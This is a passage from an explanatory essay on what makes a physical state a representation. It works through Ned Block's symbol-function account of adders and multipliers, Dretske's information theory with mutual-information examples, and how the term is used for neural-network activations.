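# What makes a physical state count as a representation: Ned Block's symbol account and its limits

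## What it means to say that one thing represents another

A representation is a state or object that is about something and that, on most accounts, can be wrong about it. The written word "Boston" represents a city, a pattern of coloured dots on a television screen can represent the full moon, and a row of voltages inside a pocket calculator can represent the number five. These things have almost nothing in common physically, and even the most precise measurement of the voltages would not reveal the number five in them. Philosophers have long asked what makes a physical state count as a representation. The question now also matters to people who study brains and artificial neural networks, because both groups explain what their systems do by saying that states inside them represent things.

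Words, maps, diagrams and signs may be a poor guide to representation inside a brain or an AI system. Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, observe that people get their idea of representation from these familiar examples, and that carrying assumptions over from them causes difficulties. They also find little agreement across psychology, neuroscience and AI about what the word means. Even within neuroscience, researchers agree that they need the notion but report high uncertainty about which findings count as evidence for it, according to Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*.

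One of Pohl's co-authors, the New York University philosopher Ned Block, had worked on the problem from the side of computers three decades earlier. Block's *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* (1995) is a textbook chapter on what cognitive scientists mean when they call the mind the software of the brain. Part of it explains how a machine that only shuffles physical states can nonetheless add: changes among the machine's symbols mirror relations among the numbers that the symbols stand for. The chapter appeared in *Thinking*, the third volume of the second edition of *An Invitation to Cognitive Science*. The 1990 volume of the same name had carried a chapter by Block called "The Computer Model of the Mind", which Philosophie.ch's bibliography *Ned Block* lists, and the later text is in all likelihood a revision of it. (Some catalogues date the later title to 1990 as well, but the text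 cites work from 1994.)

### Whether, what and for whom

People often confuse three questions about representation: whether a state represents anything, what it represents, and for whom or for what it does so. Answering one can leave the others open. Scholars are confident that inscriptions in Linear A, the undeciphered script of Bronze Age Crete, represent something, but nobody can say what most of them mean. Anyone can see what a crack in a rock that happens to spell "Boston" would represent if it represented anything, but it is unclear whether it does.

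A printed word clearly represents something for people who read the language. A calculator's state might represent something for the person looking at the display, for the circuit itself, or for both. Nobody reads the states inside a brain, so the natural candidate there is the rest of the brain. Pohl and colleagues accordingly count it as a separate finding that a neural response is "functional", meaning that it makes information available to other processes, such as those that produce movement.

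### Vehicle and content, numeral and number

Philosophers call a physical state or pattern that represents something a vehicle, and what it represents its content. When "Boston" is written on a page, the vehicle is some ink and the content is a city. Block remarks that the city has bad drivers in it, while the word has six letters and no people or cars.

The number 1 and the numeral '1' are easy to confuse, and Block spends some time on the difference because his account of computers depends on it. A numeral is a symbol, a mark of a certain kind, and a number is what the numeral denotes. The numerals 'II' and 'two' denote the same number, so one content can have many vehicles. The numeral '10' denotes ten in decimal notation and two in binary, which uses only the digits '0' and '1', so one type of vehicle can also have different contents.

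The calculator adds a further layer, because its circuits contain no written digits either. Block describes computer parts that rest in one of two states, such as 4 volts or 7 volts, and says that such a state "realizes" a digit. Three of these parts, side by side, might be at 4, 7 and 4 volts. If 4 volts counts as '1' and 7 volts as '0', the row realizes the binary numeral '101', which denotes five. If 7 volts counts as '1' and 4 volts as '0', the same row realizes '010', which denotes two. So the remark that a calculator "has a five in it" may be about the number five, a numeral or some voltages, and what is true of one is often false of the others. For example, only the voltages can drop when the battery runs low.

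Content also differs from what a system does with it. In Block's example, the fear that there will be nuclear war might lead one person to work for disarmament, while the belief that there will be nuclear war might lead another to emigrate to Australia. The fear and the belief have the same content, but the two people behave differently because they stand in different relations to it.

### Misrepresentation

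Block's example of a false representation is the sentence "Bruce Springsteen was born in the USSR". It represents Springsteen as having been born in the Soviet Union, but he wasn't. The sentence can be false only if its content doesn't change to fit the facts. If it had been about whoever was in fact born in the USSR, it would not have been false.

Misrepresentation is harder to identify in a machine. Suppose someone types 5 into the calculator and a failing part leaves the row of voltages at 4, 7 and 7, which realizes '100', or four. One could say that the calculator has misrepresented the number typed, that it now correctly represents four, or that it has merely broken and represents nothing. The voltages are consistent with all three descriptions. To call the state an error, one needs a standard for what it was supposed to represent, and the physical facts about the circuit do not obviously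 provide one.

The user can supply the standard, since she knows what she typed. But many philosophers want an account of mental representation that needs no outside interpreter to judge whether a state is accurate. A forum post on AI interpretability, *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, describes this as a demand for states that misrepresent "by their own lights", and traces the point to the philosopher Franz Brentano some 150 years ago. The post admits that it is strange to ask for one group of atoms to be wrong about something.

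The possibility of error applies more clearly to some representations than to others, which is why the definition at the start says "on most accounts". A single word is neither true nor false until someone uses it, for instance by writing "Boston" under a photograph of Chicago. Pohl and colleagues note that imaginings and representations of goals can occur whatever the state of the world is. For example, a plan to paint a fence green is not mistaken just because the fence is still white.

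### Original and derived content

A printed word means what it does because people use it that way. Content that something has only because of how people use or read it is derived content. Original content is the content that a system's representations have for that system. Block, who takes this distinction from the philosophers John Searle and John Haugeland, points out that people can change derived content at will. They could decide tomorrow that the name "McCarthy" will represent Noam Chomsky, and from then on it would. Original content, in Block's phrase, is "not subject to our whim". If all of someone's neighbours agreed to treat her belief about the moon as a belief about Mars, it would still be about the moon.

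Derived content is still content. Block says that words on a page and images on a television screen have intentionality, the philosophers' term for aboutness (it has no special connection with intending to do things). A word represents something for its readers, and its dependence on them is no reason to think that it represents nothing.

A television picture is slightly hard to classify under this division. Its content depends partly on its viewers, but they cannot turn a live picture of the moon into a picture of Mars just by agreeing to, because the camera was pointing at the moon. A calculator is even harder to classify. The digits on its display clearly have derived content, but people disagree about whether any state inside it also has content for the calculator. People have the same dispute about large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. According to Sprevak and Fallon's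 summary, Raphaël Millière and Dimitri Coelho Mollo argue that these models' representations have content of their own, in addition to the derived content that readers and social conventions give to text, and that this does not require senses or a body.

### What activations and weights are

An artificial neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of steps called layers. Each layer has its own table of numbers, the weights. To compute each number in its output, the layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight and adds the products. In a common design, it then replaces any negative total with zero. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input, and it becomes the input of the next layer.

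A toy network for judging film reviews shows the arithmetic. Its input is two numbers, a count of favourable words and a count of unfavourable ones. Its first layer has three pairs of weights, (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0.5, 2), and so produces three numbers. For a review with two favourable words and one unfavourable word the totals are

- 1 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 2
- −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1, which becomes 0
- 0.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 3

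and the activation is (2, 0, 3). Other reviews give other activations:

| Review | Favourable words | Unfavourable words | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Funny and moving, but long" | 2 | 1 | (2, 0, 3) |
| "Tedious" | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 2) |
| "Not bad, never dull" | 0 | 2 | (0, 2, 4) |

The weights are the same in every row, roughly as a calculator's wiring is the same for every sum. The activations change with the input, like the calculator's voltages during different sums. In a real network, nobody picks the weights by hand. A training procedure adjusts them little by little until the outputs improve. The activations may be thousands of numbers long, and no designer has decided what any of those numbers should stand for.

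People understandably call such lists representations. The middle number in the toy activation rises above zero exactly when unfavourable words outnumber favourable ones. Later layers receive only the activation, not the review itself, so if the network is to call a review negative, something in that list has to stand in for the review's being negative. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes the same intuition about networks that process language, which is that because their task is linguistic, they do it by representing linguistic properties of their inputs.

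Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that machine-learning researchers sometimes use "representation" loosely for any intermediate activation pattern, whether or not it clearly has the function of carrying content. They reserve the term for parts of a system whose function is to carry content about things outside the system and so to drive appropriate behaviour. They suspect the looser usage arose because people assume that activations are representations in this narrower sense, but that assumption needs evidence in each case.

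The word "feature", which researchers use for what a network picks up on, blurs the distinction between vehicle and content in the same way. Williams and colleagues point out that it sometimes refers to part of the network, such as a single neuron (one position in the list) or a direction in the space of possible activations (a pattern spread over many positions), and sometimes to something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Which contents a network has learned to represent and which parts of its activations are the vehicles are separate questions, and a researcher can make progress on either without resolving the other.

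The last row of the table shows why the narrower sense is hard to apply. "Not bad, never dull" is a kind review, but its middle number is the highest of the three. That number misrepresents the review if it represents it as hostile, but is correct if it represents only that unfavourable words outnumber favourable ones. The arithmetic is the same on both readings. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster doubt that the AI notion should be held to such standards. In a paper that Sprevak and Fallon also summarise, they argue that "representation" in AI differs fundamentally from the notion in cognitive science, partly in what it takes to misrepresent something.

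### Five views

Several accounts of what makes a state a representation are in play, and nothing stops a person from combining some of them.

- On the symbol-function view, a state represents by working as a symbol, something that owes its identity to its function in a system rather than to its physical make-up, and the changes that the system makes to its symbols match relations among what the symbols mean.
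- On the information view, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as the rings in a trunk carry information about the age of the tree.
- On the use-and-history view, a state represents something when a system uses the state as a guide to that thing, in a way that selection or learning explains.
- On the structural view, a state represents when relations among vehicles match relations among things in the world and the system exploits the match.
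- On the interpreter view, what a state represents depends at least partly on an observer's choice or explanatory purpose.

The symbol-function view draws on Block's chapter, but its strict form, on which a state represents *only if* it works as such a symbol, should not be attributed to him. Block explains how a device can add numbers by manipulating symbols. He accepts that printed words and television images are about things, though they process nothing, and he says that the computer model of the mind has "no account of intentionality that comes along for free".

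## Block's account: symbols whose transformations mirror their meanings

Block does explain how a calculator can add correctly although nothing inside it responds to numbers. Its parts respond to voltages, and a number has no voltage, weight or position that could affect them. Yet the calculator reliably gives 2 for 1 + 1. Block's example is a common type of adding circuit, simplified to add only single digits.

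### Two gates that add

The circuit consists of two gates, components that each take two inputs and give one output. Every input and output is either a '0' or a '1'. An AND gate outputs '1' if both inputs are '1', and otherwise '0'. An EXCLUSIVE-OR gate outputs '1' if its inputs differ and '0' if they are the same. Both digits being added go to both gates. The AND gate fills the left-hand box of the answer and the EXCLUSIVE-OR gate fills the right-hand box. The answer is in binary, so '10' denotes two.

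There are only four sums to try:

| Sum | AND gate (left box) | EXCLUSIVE-OR gate (right box) | Answer | Number denoted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 + 0 | '0' | '0' | '00' | 0 |
| 0 + 1 | '0' | '1' | '01' | 1 |
| 1 + 0 | '0' | '1' | '01' | 1 |
| 1 + 1 | '1' | '0' | '10' | 2 |

In the first three rows, the EXCLUSIVE-OR gate's output is the sum, and the AND gate only puts a zero in front. The AND gate is needed for 1 + 1, which requires a carry.

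To build the gates, an engineer needs physical states to serve as '1' and '0'. If 4 volts serves as '1' and 7 volts as '0', an AND gate is any device that puts out 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts and 7 volts otherwise. (If the engineer swaps the labels, the same device is an "inclusive or" gate.) The states needn't be electrical. Block describes an AND gate made of a cat and three mice, in which a fed mouse realizes '1' and a hungry mouse realizes '0'. Two mice are the inputs. When only one gets out to its cheese, the cat does not pull on its leash hard enough to move anything. When both get out, the cat sees them and strains harder, and the leash lifts a gate that lets the third mouse reach its cheese.

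The cat-and-mouse gate would do the same job in the adder as the electrical one, though more slowly. Block calls a component like this a "primitive processor". Cognitive scientists need to know what it does, but they can leave how it works to another discipline, in this case the study of cat behavior.

### Two functions and the condition that links them

Block describes what the adder does in two ways. One description maps numerals onto numerals, and he calls it the symbol function:

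- '0', '0' → '0'
- '0', '1' → '1'
- '1', '0' → '1'
- '1', '1' → '10'

The other maps numbers onto numbers, and he calls it the semantic function:

- 0, 0 → 0
- 0, 1 → 1
- 1, 0 → 1
- 1, 1 → 2

The lists look almost the same, but they hold for different reasons. The symbol function holds because of how the machine works. When '1' and '1' are at the inputs, they cause '10' to appear in the answer boxes. The semantic function is arithmetic and would hold even if nobody had ever built a machine. The difference is clearest in the last line, because the numeral '10' has two digits and the number 2 has none.

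Block calls the relation between the two functions an isomorphism, a sameness of structure. In his view this is what explains how a device that manipulates symbols manages to add numbers. He puts the point in words, but an equation makes it easier to test. The correspondence condition is

I(t(s)) = f(I(s)) for every possible input s

where

- s is an input to the machine, here a pair of numerals
- t is the transformation, the causal step that turns the input into an output
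- I is the interpretation, the mapping from numerals to the numbers they denote (given a pair of numerals, it yields a pair of numbers)
- f is the matching operation on the contents, here addition.

On the left side, we run the machine and then read the answer. On the right side, we read the inputs and then do the arithmetic. The condition requires both results to be the same number.

For 1 + 1, s is the pair '1', '1'. On the left side, the machine turns this pair into '10', so t(s) = '10', and in binary I('10') = 2. On the right side, I(s) is the pair of numbers 1 and 1, and f(1, 1) = 1 + 1 = 2. The two sides are equal, as they are for the other three sums.

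The condition fails if someone replaces the EXCLUSIVE-OR gate with an inclusive-or gate, which outputs '1' when at least one input is '1'. The first three sums still come out right, but '1' and '1' now produce '11', which denotes three, while f(1, 1) is two. The altered circuit is not an adder, even if nobody ever uses it for 1 + 1, because the condition covers every sum the machine could do. Block also uses this requirement against John Searle's suggestion that even a wall can count as a computer.

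The condition also explains why calculators are useful. Someone who doesn't know the product of two numbers can type in their numerals and read off the answer. She can rely on it because the numeral the machine displays stands for the product of the numbers she entered. She needs to know how to read the numerals but not how to multiply, and the machine needs only the right pattern of causes and effects.

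"Isomorphism" is a slightly stronger word than the equation requires. An isomorphism pairs items one to one, but several numerals can denote the same number, as '1' and '01' do. Mathematicians call the looser relation a homomorphism, and Block's explanation of the adder seems to need nothing stricter.

### Cummins's adding machine

The philosopher Robert Cummins had given a very similar account of adding machines in 1989. In his example, we interpret both the button presses and the displays as numbers. If someone presses the buttons we interpret as n and m, the machine normally shows a display we interpret as n + m. Cummins compared the arrangement to London's Tower Bridge, with physical causes and effects along the lower span, addition along the upper one, and interpretation running up the towers. Under the correspondence condition, both routes lead to the same number, whether we interpret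 the button presses and then add, or let the machine run and then interpret its display.

Egan gives a short definition of the same sort in *How to Think about Mental Content* and acknowledges its similarity to Cummins's idea. On her definition, a physical system computes addition if its types of physical state can be mapped to numbers so that its causal transitions correspond to sums.

Like Block's account, Cummins's covers sums that nobody actually does, since his condition is about what would happen if someone pressed the buttons. The word "normally" in his condition also lets a machine count as adding even if it sometimes breaks down. The two accounts differ in how they link physical events to numbers. Cummins links them directly, but Block puts numerals in between, so that 4 volts realizes '1', and '1' denotes the number one. This intermediate step makes no difference to saying that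 a machine adds, but it matters for explaining why the circuit is designed the way it is.

### Numbers in the program, numerals in the gates

Block's other machine multiplies by repeated addition. It has three registers, which are places for storing numerals. Registers M and N hold the two numbers to be multiplied, and register A, which starts at zero, is for the answer. The program checks whether N holds 0. If it does, the machine stops. If not, the machine subtracts 1 from N, adds M to A, and checks again. For 3 times 2 it goes like this:

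| Step | M | N | A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| N is not 0, so subtract 1 from N and add M to A | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| N is not 0, so subtract 1 from N and add M to A | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| N is 0, so stop | 3 | 0 | 6 |

This program works in any notation, whether its registers hold binary numerals, Roman numerals or heaps of pebbles. The answer is right because adding 3 to zero twice gives 6, which is a fact about numbers rather than notation.

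To explain why an adder contains an EXCLUSIVE-OR gate, one has to talk about binary numerals. The gate supplies the correct right-hand digit only because 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 both end in '0' in binary. In decimal they end in '0' and '2', so a device that only detects whether two digits differ would be little help. Block notes that at one level a calculator's procedures are about even smaller units, the segments that make up the numerals on its display. An '8', for example, becomes a '3' when two short segments on its left go dark.

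Block concludes that what the representations are about shifts between levels, from numbers in the multiplier and the adder to numerals in the gates. The shift typically comes at the primitive processors. But the digits to be added go directly to the gates, so the same 4 volts in an input box counts as standing for the number one when we describe the adder and for the numeral '1' when we describe the gate.

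Block's claim that number manipulation cannot explain the operation of the gates is arguably too strong. One can describe an AND gate as multiplying its inputs, because the product of two binary digits is 1 only when both are 1. An EXCLUSIVE-OR gate adds its inputs and gives the remainder after division by two. But these descriptions don't explain why the product belongs in the left-hand box. It belongs there because that box is the twos place, which is a fact about the notation. So Block seems right about what the gates contribute to the adder, even if one can describe each gate on its own in terms of numbers.

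Levels also matter because machines with the same inputs and outputs can compute differently. Block compares two multipliers that take and return decimal numerals. One converts its inputs to binary, multiplies in binary and converts back, while the other works in decimal throughout. They always give the same answers, but he denies that they are computationally equivalent, because they use different programs. A machine that looked up each product in a long stored list would give the same answers too. All three satisfy the correspondence condition for multiplication, so to tell them apart, one has to apply the condition to the steps between input and output. In the register machine, something inside denotes 0, then 3, then 6, and each change corresponds to adding 3. The look-up machine need not contain anything that does this.

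### A syntactic engine driving a semantic engine

A symbol's syntax is its form, and its semantics is its meaning. A syntactic engine is a device whose changes of state depend only on the forms of its symbols, and a semantic engine is one whose changes of state make sense given what the symbols mean. The adder is both, and in Block's phrase, the syntactic engine drives the semantic engine. Its gates respond to which digits are present, not to what the digits denote, but the result is a correct sum because the symbol function mirrors addition.

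On this account, a device can reason without containing anything that understands its symbols, just as the AND gate works without an interpreter. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* points out, an inner interpreter would itself have to get from meanings to causes somehow, and explaining how would require another interpreter inside the first.

Addition is an unusually tidy case, but Aydede's *Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains why philosophers came to expect the idea to work beyond arithmetic. A rule of logic allows anyone who has the sentences "If it rains, the match is off" and "It rains" to write down "The match is off". Someone who speaks no English could apply the rule by matching shapes, writing "B" when one string has the form "If A, B" and another has the form "A". Yet the rule never leads from true sentences to a false one. In 1930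 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that rules that operate only on form can capture every valid pattern of argument in first-order logic, the logic of words such as "and", "not", "all" and "some". Alan Turing then showed that a very simple kind of machine can carry out any such procedure. The philosopher John Haugeland, whose motto Aydede paraphrases, concluded that if one takes care of the syntax, "its semantics will take care of itself".

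The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Gödel's later incompleteness theorem limits what rules of this kind can achieve, even in mathematics. Searle, who denies that computation is intrinsic to the brain's workings, also includes this reservation when he summarises his opponents' story in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. In his summary, proof theory showed how to capture relations of meaning "within certain well known limits". Much human reasoning is also not deduction. A detective's best guess or a cook's decision to add salt may follow rules of form, but Gödel's earlier proof doesn't show that they do.

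Block nonetheless extends the picture from the adder to the brain. On his account, the brain contains symbolic structures whose causal interactions have come, through evolution and learning, to correlate with rational relations among their meanings. His example, which he admits is crude, is that people avoid swimming in shark-infested water because the brain structure 'shark' gives rise to the brain structure 'danger'. The first structure causes the second by virtue of its form, somewhat as the shape of a key determines which locks it will open (a comparison Aydede quotes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor). The inference from sharks to danger is also reasonable. The physical process could have been just as orderly if 'shark' had given rise to 'safe', but the swimmer would have been worse off.

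The example fits the correspondence condition only loosely. Two numbers have exactly one sum, but the thought of sharks can reasonably lead to thoughts of danger, teeth or a film. So for most thinking, f is not a function with one right output for each input. The condition then requires only that transitions between symbols usually follow some sensible relation between their contents.

As far as Block knows, Fodor first put this idea forward, in work of 1975 and 1980. Block also credits Daniel Dennett, who supplied the terms "syntactic engine" and "semantic engine", and a 1980 paper on "physical symbol systems" by Allen Newell, who had developed that notion with Herbert Simon. Dennett's version is more guarded than Block's. Block holds that the brain's syntactic engine drives a semantic engine, but Dennett, in *overview of my work in philosophy* (2010), a repost of an account of his career,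 describes brains as "syntactic engines that can mimic the competence of semantic engines". On this view, brains only approximate the sensitivity to meaning that people attribute to one another in ordinary talk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this picture a compatibility proof. It shows that a process can be purely causal and still respect the meanings of its symbols, which some philosophers had doubted, but it is weak evidence that human thought works this way. The encyclopedia also points out that the meanings that track syntax in a computing machine are conventional, such as the convention that a certain string of binary digits represents a certain integer. If the brain's symbols have original content, which does not depend on anybody's conventions, then the success of calculators does not yet show that such content can track syntax too. The shark example assumes that it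 can, and nobody seems to have shown that this assumption is false.

### What makes a state a symbol

Block thinks that researchers would first have to work out the rational relations among a person's states of mind. Only then could they pick out aspects of those states that count as symbols because of what they do. "Function is what gives a symbol its identity", he writes, so on his account a neuroscientist could not open a skull, identify symbols just by looking and then translate them.

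He says this is true even of letters on a page, though habit makes it hard to notice. To demonstrate it, he prints a sentence with '%' in place of one letter, producing words such as "som%thing" and "whos%". Readers easily work out that '%' is an 'e' because it appears everywhere an 'e' would, although it looks nothing like one. Readers of unfamiliar handwriting also identify odd squiggles from the words around them.

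One physical state can also be different symbols in different devices. Block notes that an engineer could build another AND gate in which 7 volts is a '1' and 4 volts is a '0'. The shape of a mark or the voltage of a circuit is therefore not enough to determine which symbol it is. In the original AND gate, 4 volts is a '1' because two inputs at 4 volts produce an output at 4 volts and no other combination of inputs does. A fed mouse has that function in the cat-and-mouse gate, so it is a '1' there.

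All this concerns which symbol something is, not what the symbol means. The '%' passage shows that a mark is the letter 'e', but the letter 'e' isn't about anything. One could hold that function settles a symbol's identity while something else, such as its connection with the outside world, settles its content. The theory that function settles content as well is called functional role semantics. It is easy to slide from the claim about identity to the claim about content because both use the word "function".

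### Whether the meanings do any explaining

If symbols have their effects only because of their forms, cognitive science may not need to mention meanings. The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that it could do without them. On Block's simplified version of the argument, syntactic explanations are better in two ways. First, they are more general. Mrs. T, an old woman with severe memory loss, still answers "McKinley was assassinated" when asked what happened to McKinley, but she cannot say whether he is alive or dead. It is doubtful that she believes he was assassinated, yet a syntactic theory could still describe the symbols in her head and predict what she will say. Second, syntactic explanations are finer-grained. Someone who stores the belief that all men are mortal as "All nonmortals are nonmen" will be slower to conclude that he himself is mortal, although the two forms have the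 same content.

Block replies that this reasoning would do away with syntax too. Chemistry is finer-grained than syntax and also more general, since there could be creatures that are chemically like us but have no parts that function as symbols. By the same standard, chemistry would have to give way to physics. He calls this objection the Reductionist Cruncher. Each level of description is better in some respects and worse in others. We can predict from a computer's circuits, but not from its program, that it will fail when it overheats. But a description of the program also applies to a machine that runs it with gears and pulleys instead of circuits.

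The reply rebuts the claim that a lower level always discredits the ones above it. It doesn't show that descriptions in terms of content are good explanations in any particular case, which Block says only empirical work can settle. The case is strong for the multiplier, because saying that it adds M to A, N times over, explains why the answer is 6 whether the device is electrical or mechanical, binary or decimal. An account in terms of gates would have to be different for each design.

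### What Block does and does not claim

Block himself holds that the match between the symbol function and the semantic function explains how a machine adds. He also holds that a symbol's function makes it the symbol it is, and that the brain is a syntactic engine. He does not say that the match gives the symbols their meaning. After discussing the syntactic engine, he admits that nothing in the chapter so far amounts to an account of aboutness. He writes that the computer model has a "natural and straightforward" account of intelligence, but that an account of intentionality does not come "for free".

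Breaking multiplication down into addition and subtraction explains a multiplier's ability to multiply, because the parts have simpler abilities than the whole. It does not explain how a register can be about the number three, because the adder's states are about numbers just as much as the multiplier's are. At the level of the gates, the states are about numerals instead of numbers, but this still does not explain how a state can be about anything. Block also thinks that aboutness depends partly on a system's causal history, which an analysis of its present workings leaves out.

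Block then describes a view that would fill the gap, which he calls "a kind of orthodoxy". He means that other views are largely defined as responses to it, not that most researchers believe it. On this view, the contents of a person's thoughts are the meanings of symbols in her head. In Fodor's version, to believe that grass grows is to have in one's "Belief Box" an internal sentence that means that grass grows. "Belief Box" is a label for whatever role beliefs play in the mind. The symbols get their meanings from their roles in perception, thought and action. Block supports this claim about meaning by recalling that he learned the vocabulary of Newtonian mechanics by using it, and he defends the idea of an internal language against several objections. But he calls both parts of the view controversial. He thinks one of the best arguments for an internal language, that anybody who can think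 that Mary loves John can think that John loves Mary, is convincing for conscious thought but much weaker for unconscious processes.

The claim that *only* symbols represent is different from all of these. The orthodox account says that the right kind of symbol processing is enough to give a system states that are about things, which leaves open whether something else could also be enough. Block never claims that only symbols represent, and his examples of printed words and television pictures count against it. A supporter of the stricter claim could set those examples aside by restricting it to original content. But Block also says that the theory of an internal language is a theory of human beings, and that it allows for creatures that have beliefs without any explicit representations.

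## The information view and the everyday sense of representing

In everyday speech, many things count as representing something even though nothing processes them as symbols. The rings in a stump represent the tree's age, and a photograph represents the person in it. These examples suggest that representing takes much less than the workings of an adder, but they mix two relations, only one of which is a matter of information.

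### Natural signs and patterns that people read

Smoke is a natural sign of fire, and spots can be a natural sign of measles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* explains that, under suitable background conditions, a natural sign occurs only if the thing it indicates is there. If Colleen's spots indicate measles in this sense, she has measles. But someone could say "Colleen currently has measles" when she is well, and the sentence would still be about her having measles. The sentence's content is derived, whereas the spots would indicate measles even if nobody had ever studied the disease.

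A photograph fits partly under the information view and partly under the everyday sense of representing. In the encyclopedia's example, a photo shows Judy and not her identical twin Trudy, although it looks just as much like Trudy. Judy was in front of the camera, so the photo depends on her as spots depend on measles. But people also use photographs, and if a newspaper prints this one above a story about Trudy, its readers will take it to represent Trudy.

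Neither relation requires the vehicle's own system to transform symbols. The tree does not process its rings, and only readers process a printed word. The information view takes natural signs as its model and holds that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Words fit this view badly, since the false sentence about Springsteen means that he was born in the USSR but carries no information that he was. A supporter can reply that words have only derived content and that the view is about everything else.

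### Dretske's definition

The philosopher Fred Dretske worked out a detailed theory of natural information in a book of 1981. In his own summary of it, *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), he defines what a signal carries in terms of probability. A signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where

- r is the signal, such as the reading on a fuel gauge
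- s is F is the condition at the source, such as there being fuel in the tank
- k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities.

A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank if its reading makes this certain and the driver didn't already know it. This certainty must come from a lawful dependence between the reading and the fuel. A thermometer in one room carries no information about a second room that happens to be equally warm, because it would have given the same reading even if the second room had been cold.

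Dretske held that information in this sense existed before there was anyone to interpret it, and that minds developed out of it. This is much of the theory's appeal to philosophers who want to explain aboutness without an outside interpreter.

The theory also separates information from meaning. When Herman says that he won't come to a party, his words mean only that he won't come, but his saying them may also carry the information that he dislikes the host or that he speaks English. A signal generally carries many pieces of information, since any signal that carries the information that something is square also carries the information that it is a rectangle.

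Dretske had three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, if 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a ball is red and the information that it is large without carrying the information that it is both. Each could be 0.91 probable while the combination was less than 0.9 probable. Second, information could be lost through repeated copying, since a reliable copy of a reliable copy can fall below the threshold. Third, Dretske wanted information to be good enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

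Patrick Suppes objected in *Probability and information* (1983) that some errors have no cause that anyone can identify and remove, so a theory of observation must allow for them. Few real instruments, neurons or network layers would meet a literal reading of Dretske's standard. Researchers who measure information in brains and networks mostly use a graded notion instead.

Dretske thought that a belief is a structure that has acquired, through learning, the role of carrying certain information, and that a belief is false when the structure fails in that role. The simple information view, on which carrying information is enough for representing, is stronger than Dretske's own view, much as the claim that only symbols represent is stronger than Block's.

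### How much information an unreliable signal carries

The graded notion is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the formula

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where

- H(X) is the entropy of X, the average surprise at learning its value
- H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows Y.

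The surprise at an outcome of probability p is log₂(1/p), measured in bits. An outcome that was certain has a surprise of 0 bits, and a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit.

Suppose a warning light is meant to be on when a distant valve is open and off when it is closed. The valve is open half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. The light is right 90% of the time, whichever position the valve is in. For someone who can see the light, the valve is as expected with probability 0.9, a surprise of 0.152 bits, and otherwise with probability 0.1, a surprise of 3.322 bits. The average is

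H(X|Y) = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits

so the light carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the valve. The same calculation for other lights gives:

| How often the light is right | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

A light that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right, because anyone who knows about the fault can reverse the reading.

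The result also depends on how often the valve is open. If it were open only 1% of the time, the light that is right 90% of the time would carry about 0.025 bits. When the light came on, the valve would be closed in about 92% of cases.

The 90% light never carries the information that the valve is open by Dretske's definition, but it carries about half of what there is to know by the graded measure. The graded measure suits noisy systems better, but it gives an average amount of information and does not specify a content. Dretske points out that one can average the amounts of information in two messages, one about a grandmother's stroke and one about a daughter's wedding, but not what the messages are about.

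### Why any hidden layer counts in machine learning

The loose use of "representation" in machine learning fits the information view, because the term covers the activation of any hidden layer, meaning any layer between a network's input and output. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace the term's central place to a 2015 article by Yann LeCun and colleagues, which introduced deep learning as a way of learning representations at several levels. Each layer turns the representation at one level into a slightly more abstract one. In an image classifier, for example, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects.

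There are good practical reasons for this usage. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) observe in *Use and usability* that it lets researchers study mathematical properties of activations without first settling what a real representation is. On one proposal, the best representation for a task keeps all the information in the input that bears on the task and discards everything else. An engineer can measure how far a layer falls short of this ideal, and a layer that falls short still counts as a representation, though a worse one. Under the information view, researchers can also test for a representation by recording inputs and internal states together and checking whether one depends on the other.

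### What later layers can add

A later layer cannot contain information about the input that the layer before it lacked. If X is the input, Y is an earlier layer's activation and Z is a later activation computed from Y alone, then

I(X, Z) ≤ I(X, Y)

This is the data processing inequality, and it holds because the later layer has no other access to the input. Suppose a second warning light copies the first one correctly 90% of the time. The second light agrees with the valve when both lights work or both fail, so the probability that it agrees is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It carries about 0.32 bits about the valve, down from 0.53 for the first light.

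The toy network for film reviews loses information even earlier. "Not bad, never dull" and "Bad and dull" each contain no favourable words and two unfavourable ones, so both produce the activation (0, 2, 4). No later layer could distinguish the reviews.

Later layers can still make information easier to use. The two digits that enter Block's adder already settle whether they differ, but a device that only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold cannot detect whether they do. The EXCLUSIVE-OR gate puts the answer into a single digit, which such a device can read. In Baker and colleagues' example from vision, the retina's output contains information about which objects a person is looking at, but a simple weighted sum can recover it only after much further processing.

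If representing is just carrying information, as the information view holds, then the pixels of an image already represent everything about the scene that any layer of a network represents, and usually more. The view therefore doesn't explain why a network should have further layers. To explain what those layers are for, we have to consider the format of the information and what could use it.

### Information, usability and use

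Baker and colleagues separate these considerations into three levels at which researchers think about representation:

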